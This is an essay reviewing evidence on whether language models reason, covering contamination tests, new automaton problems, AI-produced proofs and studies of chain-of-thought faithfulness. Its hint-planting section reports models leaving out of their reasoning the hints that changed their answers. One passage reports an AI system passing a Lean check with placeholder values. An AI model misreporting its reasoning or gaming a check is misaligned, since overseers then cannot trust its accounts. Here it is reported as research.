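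On the full set of problems, 142 people were right 71 per cent of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan also tested 46 models, which tended to have difficulty with the same problems, although GPT-5.2 (87 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent) scored higher than people. Inattention doesn't seem to explain people's errors, because a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions later, and defended their answers when asked for a reason. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that people wouldn't count as reasoning either under a standard that excludes models.

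The stew problem is poor evidence for this. The premises don't specify how the stew will change, and people usually mention turning on a stove because they are going to heat something. Stew is heated on stoves, while coffee on a table is probably in a cup. When more than 99 per cent of people give the "wrong" answer, they most likely understood the question differently from how it was intended. Validity depends only on form, but most everyday conclusions go beyond their premises, and for those conclusions a change of subject can rightly change the answer.

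Some of their other problems avoid this difficulty. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People answered about 58 per cent of problems like this correctly when the objects were nearby and 64 per cent when they were distant, such as cities, though the kind of object should make no difference. The wrong answers are real failures, and they count against the claim that the people who gave them were applying a general rule at the time, just as they would for a model.

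They don't show that those people lack the rule. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people may have the rule and still make errors, citing a 2020 paper by Chaz Firestone on performance and competence, but reply that errors this predictable are unlikely to be lapses. The results on Wason's cards cast doubt on that reply. In an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, academic mathematicians got the version with arbitrary letters and numbers right less than half the time, yet mathematicians have the rule, since they constantly use the contrapositive in proofs.

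Mathematicians can be expected to know the logical rule that Wason's puzzle tests, but they often fail the puzzle, so a failure is only weak evidence that someone lacks the rule. Suppose that 55 per cent of people who have the rule fail, compared with 90 per cent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio for one failure is 0.55 / 0.9, or about 0.6, which lowers the probability that someone has the rule from 50 per cent to only 38 per cent. This weakness in the puzzle as a test of competence applies equally to models and people. The failures are still errors, and the weakness doesn't excuse a model that fails where people with the same instructions and the same chance to think usually succeed.

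## Solving problems whose answers cannot have been memorised

Rewording a familiar problem makes it harder to answer from memory, but a model may still recognise the original and answer that instead. A model cannot recall an answer that appears nowhere in its training text, so if it solves such a problem, it got the answer some other way, though not necessarily by applying a rule of logic. How many other explanations a correct answer rules out depends on what is new about the problem.

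| What is new | Example | A right answer excludes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | Adding two random twenty-digit numbers | Recall of that answer | A heuristic that works for most problems of the type |
| The type | A puzzle with rules that the tester has just made up | Recall of the answer, or of a method taught for that type | A method borrowed from similar puzzles, or a shortcut that happens to fit |
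| The solution | An open problem in mathematics | Recall of anyone's solution, including one leaked by the tester | A recombination of published arguments, or one lucky attempt among many |

Some problems stay open because few people have tried them, not because they are hard, and others are listed as open even though they have already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a website that collects problems from the papers of the mathematician Paul Erdős. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 there, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems the site listed as open, it had solved four and found forgotten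 solutions to nine more.

Mathematicians can also set problems that they have already solved. As long as they keep their solutions private, a model can't have read them, and graders can compare its proof with a correct one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten such research problems, at least two of which had been open for years before the setters solved them.

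### Detecting contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. One way to detect it is to hide part of a question and see whether the model can restore it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 513 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. In the other they blanked out a long word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model restored at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word, and on average 72.5 per cent of questions met this criterion.

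That is probably far too high an estimate of memorisation, because someone who has never seen the exam can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, or a missing option from the other three. Reddy and Karmakar compared the missing-word results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, which are right about 0.002 per cent of the time. A better control would be newly written questions in the same style, which would show how often a model can restore text it has never seen.

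The exact wording of a wrong option is harder to guess, and five of the six models reproduced it between 13 and 21 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a wrong option or restored a missing word, while the other five restored the word at least half the time. In a related test, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29 per cent of ordinary four-option questions correctly, hardly better than guessing, so the scoring program probably misread its output.

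Reddy and Karmakar also searched the web and found matching question text together with the correct answer for 13.8 per cent of the sample. They estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points, but they calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

Researchers who have the training data can look for the documents that influenced an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this in 2024 for two models by estimating how much each document in a sample of the training data affected the probability of the model's answer. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't, but they tended to show how to solve problems of that kind, for instance with a formula or code. The same documents also influenced the answers to many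 different problems. This is what we'd expect if the models had learned a procedure from worked examples. The result tells us less about types of problem that have no worked examples in the training data.

### Public and new automaton problems

A third method is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. The two sets have to be equally hard, or a lower score on the new questions may not be due to memorisation. Researchers can check this by testing a model whose training ended before the old questions came out. It can't have memorised either set, so it should do equally well on both if the sets are equally hard.

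*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new problems about finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves it from one state to another, and it accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The model must write a machine that accepts exactly the strings that fit a description, such as all strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is *a*. A program can then check the machine.

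Shelat and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fast reasoning version of Grok 4.1 on problems about automata. All three models answered all 50 textbook questions correctly and solved between 84 and 90 per cent of 90 construction problems with solutions on the web. On 180 new problems, their accuracy was between 20.67 and 59.12 per cent. The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand and generated the other 120 from random machines, then searched the web and textbooks for matches. They conclude that success on the public problems mainly reflects memorisation.

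But the new problems were also harder. In Shelat and colleagues' main example, all three models solved the public problem about the third-to-last letter and failed a new one with two conditions: the fourth-to-last letter must be *a*, and *bb* must not appear before any *a*. The smallest correct machine has 8 states for the public problem and 17 for the new one, though they present the two as requiring similar reasoning.

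Each state needs one transition for each letter, so the model has to write at least 16 transitions for the public problem and 34 for the new one. A single wrong transition can make the whole machine wrong. If a model got each transition right 98.9 per cent of the time, it would build the smaller machine correctly 84 per cent of the time and the larger one 69 per cent, without any help from memory. But at that error rate, accuracy wouldn't fall to 21 per cent until the machines had about 70 states, and the study classes generated problems with 13 or more states as hard. So either errors increase faster than size, as they did in the arithmetic experiments, or unfamiliarity matters too. Comparing public and new problems with the same number of states would help to separate these explanations, and Shelat and colleagues have released the data needed for this.

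### New mathematics and who has checked it

A proof of an open problem is better evidence, because there was no solution to memorise and others can check every step. The most famous example so far is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart.

In a square grid of *n* points with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. A longer distance can give more pairs. Because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. That gives about 8*n* pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts them at distance 1. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no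 arrangement of points could make it grow as fast as *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The model treated grid points as numbers in a number system, then replaced that system with a sequence of richer, ever larger ones while limiting the points to a region of fixed size. Sawin explains that the more natural approach, choosing one richer system and letting the grid grow, only reproduces Erdős's old result, whichever system one chooses.

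*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, gives a simplified proof that they have verified. One of them, Daniel Litt, had checked the original proof at OpenAI's request, and another, Thomas Bloom, calls it completely valid. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues later used a system of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, the theorem-proving tool (*Beyond the Library*, 2026). Their version assumes two earlier results without proving them, much as a referee would.

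A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from formal definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions match the mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a failed attempt to formalise the same proof. The AI system represented a number field, the kind of number system the proof needs, by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted that part of the code, although it proved nothing about actual number fields. The system got stuck on the later steps and never proved the theorem.

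FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, tests final answers instead of proofs. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch had corrected the set after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The setters already know the answers, so a high score rules out memorisation only if the developer hasn't had access to the problems. A correct answer also doesn't confirm the argument behind it, because a model could get full marks by guessing a general formula from a few small cases.

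The results in OpenAI's largest release are much less certain. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among them a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in computer science. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

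OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification. Until outsiders have checked them, the manuscripts without Lean proofs are mostly evidence that the model can write plausible mathematics.

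Outsiders can recheck a Lean proof much faster. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), a paper on a related problem, builds on 70 Lean files from OpenAI's proof of a five-colour theorem. For that paper, Lean compiled the files from source and rechecked them along with everything they depend on. The paper's own theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so OpenAI's files add no hidden assumptions to them.

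### From a new proof to logical reasoning

The argument that such a proof shows logical reasoning goes like this:

1. A model produced a correct proof of a statement.
2. Nobody had proved the statement before, so the model did not recall the proof.
3. A process that did not apply valid rules would be very unlikely to produce a long proof in which every step is valid.
4. So the model probably applied valid rules.

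The main rival explanations are that the proof was the one success among a great many attempts, that the model recombined known proofs, or that other software did part of the work.

Making many attempts and keeping one that passes a check can make an unlikely success almost certain, but only if the model is already fairly good. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps, and a model that goes by resemblance gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will produce a correct proof about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible if a mechanical checker rejects the rest. If it gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in 10^30 attempts, which is too many to make even with a checker. A verified proof therefore shows that the model usually gets steps right, even if we don't know how many attempts it made. To learn how reliable it is, we need to know how many attempts failed.

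A DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine. The October manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent, before subtracting any proofs that turn out to be wrong. Developers don't always publish the number of problems attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that they came with Lean proofs, but Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

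For the unit distance problem, Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, which is evidence against someone having picked the proof from thousands of drafts. But OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems and didn't specify in its announcement how many. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, warns that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Selection is less of a concern with FrontierMath, because its problems were fixed in advance and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, so nobody could have picked out a few lucky successes.

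The model also did some of the selecting itself. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, writes that its chain of thought went quickly through a vast range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. If that description is accurate, the model had to distinguish approaches that worked from ones that didn't without using a checker, which is part of reasoning on the view that reasoning is search.

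Recombination fairly describes much of the unit distance proof. Its main ingredients were already in the literature, and Wood believes the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, and later to try number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. However, Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing their size, but found the idea too daunting.

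However, a proof can consist entirely of known theorems and still require logical reasoning, because a theorem applies only when its conditions hold. In the model's proof, a number *t* of suitable primes contributes a factor of about 2^*t*. This factor must outgrow a quantity that grows roughly like e^(*c*ℓ log ℓ), where *c* is a constant and ℓ is another number of primes, which can be chosen in the proof. It does, because known theorems allow *t* to grow in proportion to ℓ², which is faster than ℓ log ℓ. If *t* could grow only in proportion to ℓ, the construction would fail, though the text might look just as convincing. The sign error in the October manuscripts shows that a small mistake can be enough to make a proof fail. A model that chose theorems only for their resemblance to the problem would often make such mistakes. Recombining known theorems therefore weakens the claim that the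 model was original more than the claim that it reasoned validly.

OpenAI says a general-purpose model produced the unit distance proof without tools built to search for proofs, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this. People later improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results in the October manuscripts came from one fixed procedure that averaged about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, and without a full description of the procedure it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

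The unit distance proof is strong evidence that OpenAI's model can apply valid rules over a long argument, because the model could not have recalled a finished proof and is very unlikely to have produced one by blind selection. The proof is weaker evidence about how reliably the model does this.

### Right answers by unintended rules

A model can't have memorised the answer to a new problem, but it can still solve the problem by a rule that the tester didn't intend. In the ConceptARC study, Mitchell's group asked models for the rule as well as the answer grid, and about 30 per cent of the correct grids seem to have come from unintended rules.

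Suppose each example in a puzzle shows several shapes, and only the largest remains in the output. If the largest shape is also red every time, "keep the red shape" fits the examples as well as "keep the largest shape". If the largest shape in the test grid is red too, both rules give the right answer, so a correct answer is equally likely under either rule and doesn't show which one the model used. Asking the model for its rule can show this, if the model reports the rule it used. A second test grid in which the largest shape is blue would show it without relying on the model's report.

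People sometimes choose the unintended rule too, and a puzzle's few examples don't prove them wrong. A model that consistently keeps the red shape is applying a rule to its input. Its mistake shows that it didn't form the concept the puzzle was meant to test, which is a different failure from not reasoning at all.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 makes this sort of success harder. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A wrong idea about the rules tends to show up in later moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the games it uses for official scores private. People can solve all of these games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent.

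In September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which connects every developer's models to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which affect how much of the earlier game the model still has access to when it chooses a move.

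The model was the same both times, so the higher score measures the model together with OpenAI's features. The lower score also measures the model together with software, but every model gets the same software, so it is the one to use for comparing models.

The 37-point gap has two possible explanations. GPT-6 Astra may have worked out the rules of a game and then lost track of them when it could no longer see earlier moves, in which case the extra software removed that obstacle, as pencil and paper do for someone adding long numbers. Alternatively, the software may have done part of the reasoning by selecting the observations that mattered. One way to find out is to test the model on games short enough for it to see a complete, unedited record of its moves. If it still scores close to 99.9 per cent, it needed only the record. If its score falls, the selection was helping, and the next question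 is whether the software or the model made that selection.

Either score is strong evidence that the answers were not memorised. But by September the format had been public for six months, long enough for developers to train models on similar games. The hidden games were therefore no longer a new type of problem, even if the individual games were new.

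## Whether the written steps and the internal computation produce the answer

A right answer to a new problem rules out recall of that answer, but several processes could still have produced it, and a tester may not think of the inputs that would distinguish between them. Researchers therefore look for evidence about the process in the text a model writes before its answer and in the numbers inside the model as it runs.

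Nwadike and colleagues recommend studying the text a model writes, mainly because outsiders can read it, while the companies behind many leading models keep the internal computation private. They compare the situation to that of Stephen Hawking, who reasoned as well as before after he lost his speech, though other people lost access to his reasoning. Language models raise the opposite worry, since they can write fluent text that has little to do with how they got the answer.

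### One pass and many passes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every piece of the text at once, using the results of the layers below. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can compute in one pass, however hard the question is.

If each layer followed one link, a model with 60 layers would get through only 60 of the 299 comparisons in the chain between Ann and Zoe. It could get further by doubling the distance covered at each layer. One layer finds the next person in the chain for everyone at once, the layer above uses those results to find the person two places on, the one above that finds the person four places on, and so on. Nine doublings cover 512 places, and twenty cover a million. But the number of layers needed still grows with the length of the chain, so a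 long enough chain will need more layers than any fixed number, and for many procedures nobody knows a shortcut like doubling.

Computer scientists make this precise by comparing a single pass to a circuit of fixed depth, built from gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Nwadike and colleagues cite proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that one pass through a transformer, using numbers of limited precision, can do no more than such a circuit. Later work reached the same conclusion for state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers that seems to carry a running memory from word to word. The argument still has a gap because nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits are weaker than ordinary efficient programs, although specialists generally expect them to be.

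A model can do only so many dependent steps in one pass, but writing lets it do more, because a model that writes 5,000 tokens makes 5,000 passes, one after another. If a task needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, and a bare model does it reliably, the model must have used the writing for part of the computation. It may still not use the text the way a reader would understand it. If the task is short enough for a single pass, the model may not need the writing.

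### Valid steps, steps that matter and steps that report

People who doubt that a chain of thought is genuine may mean that its steps are invalid, that the steps don't cause the answer, or that the steps don't describe what caused the answer. These faults can occur separately.

| What the model does | Steps valid | Steps cause the answer | Steps report what led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two long numbers column by column and copies out the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
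| Does the same but misses a carry, and gives the wrong total that results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls the answer to a riddle, then writes a correct derivation of it | Yes | No | No |
| Takes up a professor's suggestion, talks itself into it with a bad argument, and never mentions the professor | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column concerns faithfulness as it is usually defined. But many researchers also call a chain of thought faithful when its steps cause the answer, which makes some of their disagreements look larger than they are.

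### Checking the steps

A program can check some kinds of step by redoing the arithmetic, replaying a model's calls to a search engine or running a proof through Lean. But most chains of thought are long passages of ordinary English, and no set of rules determines whether each sentence is a correct step. A person or another language model has to judge, and both can read more sense into the text than it contains.

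Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* solved it, and the path. A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is five steps from the start, and four columns and three rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. A program can therefore check every line of a record that a model writes, including whether each explored cell had the lowest score at that point.

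The models often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. The team then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained with correct records did much better than models trained on solutions alone, so the extra text helped, but apparently not because of its meaning. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group at Arizona State University, suggests that a model may only need a consistent pattern to fit.

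The swapped records show that a model can learn to benefit from text without using its meaning, but a model trained on correct records is trained differently and may still use the meaning of those records. The invalid records that came before correct paths are better evidence that it doesn't, though a record with one wrong line may still have guided the model. The models tested also had half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes, and a large model trained on millions of worked solutions may make more use of the content.

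The team also found that further training that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate but did not consistently make their records more valid, and in some cases the records got worse. This result probably does apply to larger models, because developers train reasoning models in much the same way, usually rewarding the answer and ignoring the steps. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he also doubts such training encourages faithful chains of thought.

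### Deleting and altering steps

Researchers can test whether a step contributes to the answer by changing the step and measuring the effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured its confidence in the answer that its full chain of thought had led to. They also repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered, because a step that merely confirms a result may matter only when an earlier step is wrong. The following calculation for one step uses invented figures.

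| | Confidence, step intact | Confidence, step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The step's score is the average of the two differences, ignoring minus signs, which here is 0.155. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its work. When the researchers altered earlier numbers, the model sometimes ignored a correct check and gave the wrong answer.

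These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. The test has the model answer immediately after the step, so it misses any effect the step has through later ones. Early in a long solution, the model may have almost no confidence in the eventual answer whether or not the step is intact, so the step scores close to zero even if everything after it depends on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average.

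They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. The first result doesn't show that the low-scoring steps were unnecessary, because later steps can repeat what earlier ones worked out. If one step works out that 12 × 7 is 84 and the next adds 16 to 84, deleting the first leaves the 84 in place, even though the model may have needed that step to get it.

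Training a model to write less is a better test of whether it needs all this text. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened solutions, and its average chain of thought on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88 per cent. They describe this as a 66 per cent reduction, but the new length is 67 per cent of the original, which is a reduction of a third. This model could therefore reach the same accuracy with about a third less text, but only after more training.

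Deleting high-scoring steps shows that some of the text affects the answer, but not that the model reasons from it. Under Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval, the text also affects the answer, by prompting the model's memory. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by changing a step and checking which new answer the model gives. If the 84 is changed to 85, a model that reasons from the step should answer 101 instead of 100. If the model uses the text only as a prompt to memory, there is no particular reason to expect 101. The score used by Zhao and colleagues measures only how far confidence in the old answer falls.

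### Dots in place of words

A model may also benefit from extra text with no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by researchers at New York University, found that transformers could use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought on certain tasks.

Each dot gives the layers another place to compute, and later positions in the text can use what the layers computed there, even though the dot itself holds no result. Because the dots are fixed in advance, the model can process them all at once. The dots therefore add room for parallel work, such as comparing many pairs of numbers, but they don't add successive passes. The model still needs written results to follow a long chain in which each link determines the next. This explanation fits one experiment in the paper, in which models trained on a mixture of dots and steps adapted to each problem gained nothing from the dots on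 the longer problems.

Large models now get some benefit from dots with only a few examples in the prompt and no special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called two-fact addition from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. Counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. Dots placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't draw on the question while processing text that comes before it.

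These gains are small compared with what written steps can achieve on long problems, but dots are a good control for a chain of thought. If a model does better with 200 tokens of reasoning than with none, some of the gain may come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, and a comparison with 200 dots would show how much.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model reports what led to its answer, experimenters need to know something that influenced the answer, so they plant a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the chain of thought should mention it.

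The best-known study of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

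Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions. The proportion of decisive hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The proportion also depended on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score for a model would therefore mean very little.

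Deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint is also difficult. Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models in these studies are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is probably real.

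Hint tests, like invariance tests, need a repeated-question control. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, but 10 would have switched without the hint. The hint did not cause those 10 switches, so the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Too many internal operations contribute to an answer for a few paragraphs of English to mention them all. Their own hint tests on three small models classed at least 80 per cent of cases as unfaithful, in line with earlier studies. They then examined those cases using other methods.

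In one test, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the text affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. They count these chains of thought as faithful by this second measure. It tests whether the steps cause the answer, while the hint test checks whether they report its cause, so a chain of thought can pass one and fail the other, like the one in the table that never mentions the professor.

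They also collected many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90 per cent when *k* was 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model was using the hint even when it didn't mention it. However, if each attempt independently has a 15 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is 1 − 0.85^16, or 93 per cent. The figure rises with *k* whenever the rate isn't zero, and a reader of a single chain of thought would still have an 85 per cent chance of not learning about the hint.

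Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance mentions should produce similar growth for every hint, yet the figure stayed nearly flat for two less obvious hints, one hidden in formatting code and one marked by black squares. But chance mentions would produce similar growth only if they were about equally common for each hint. If a model mentions a hint by chance in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6 per cent. We would expect these curves if models often mention professors and hardly ever mention black squares.

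Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the written steps. They pair the prompt from one run with the chain of thought from another, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Prompt | Chain of thought from the run | Probability of the hinted option |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Without the hint | 30% |
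| Without the hint | With the hint | 35% |

The hint's direct effect is 20 points, and its effect through the text is 25. In the professor-hint experiments, the effect through the text was reliably above zero for all three small models, even when the text didn't mention the hint. So the text can pass on the hint's influence. But this would also happen if the model had settled on C because of the professor and then written a justification recommending C, so the result doesn't rule out an explanation made up afterwards.

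The language model that judged whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31 per cent of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of comparisons using only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They are right that a missing hint doesn't show that the written steps played no part in producing the answer, or that what they say is false. But the hint in these tests changed the answer, so it was more than one minor influence among thousands. An explanation that leaves it out gives the reader a wrong idea of why the model chose C. Even if the rest is accurate, the chain of thought is unfaithful in the respect that matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

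### The critics and Bubeck

Merrill, who worked on the 2024 dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything. Kambhampati goes further and says that taking the meaning of the steps seriously is a scientific "rabbit hole." Bubeck, who takes the opposite view, told the magazine that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can look at its chain of thought for the unit distance proof.

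The experiments support Merrill's statement that there is no guarantee the content of the written steps affects the answer, but not the stronger claim that it has no effect in the best models. Almost all the experiments used small models or models with public weights, and even in those models some steps clearly affected the answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on those models.

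Bubeck's appeal to the text is also inconclusive. The maze and hint experiments show that text can look like reasoning without being the reasoning that produced the answer, and OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning for the unit distance proof, not the raw text. The fixed-depth argument supports him better. A proof that long almost certainly takes more dependent steps than a single pass can provide, so the model must have relied on what it had written to complete some of them. OpenAI could test how much it relied on the raw text by changing an intermediate result there and checking whether the model uses the changed result, notices the error or continues unaffected.

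### Changing the inside of a model

At each layer, a model holds a list of thousands of numbers, called an internal representation, for every piece of text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read information from these lists, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may never use it.

Experimenters can test whether an internal representation helps produce an answer by changing it and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal components representing Texas with those representing California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If the Texas components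 had been only a by-product, replacing them would not have produced the capital of California. The model had linked two facts in a single pass without writing out any steps.

### Three ways to add

Interventions have found quite different methods of addition in different networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network turned each number *a* into an angle, *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by 113. It then combined the angles for *a* and *b* using the school formula

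cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

along with the matching formula for the sine. Each possible answer *c* got a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. With only one value of *w*, the runner-up can score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so the network added up the scores for several values, which agree only on the right answer. When the team removed the angles that their account relied on, the network failed. When they removed everything else, it did no worse.

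The network learned this general algorithm without anyone programming it in. It saw fewer than a third of the possible sums in training and got the rest right. This shows that training can produce a rule, but the network was tiny and did only this task.

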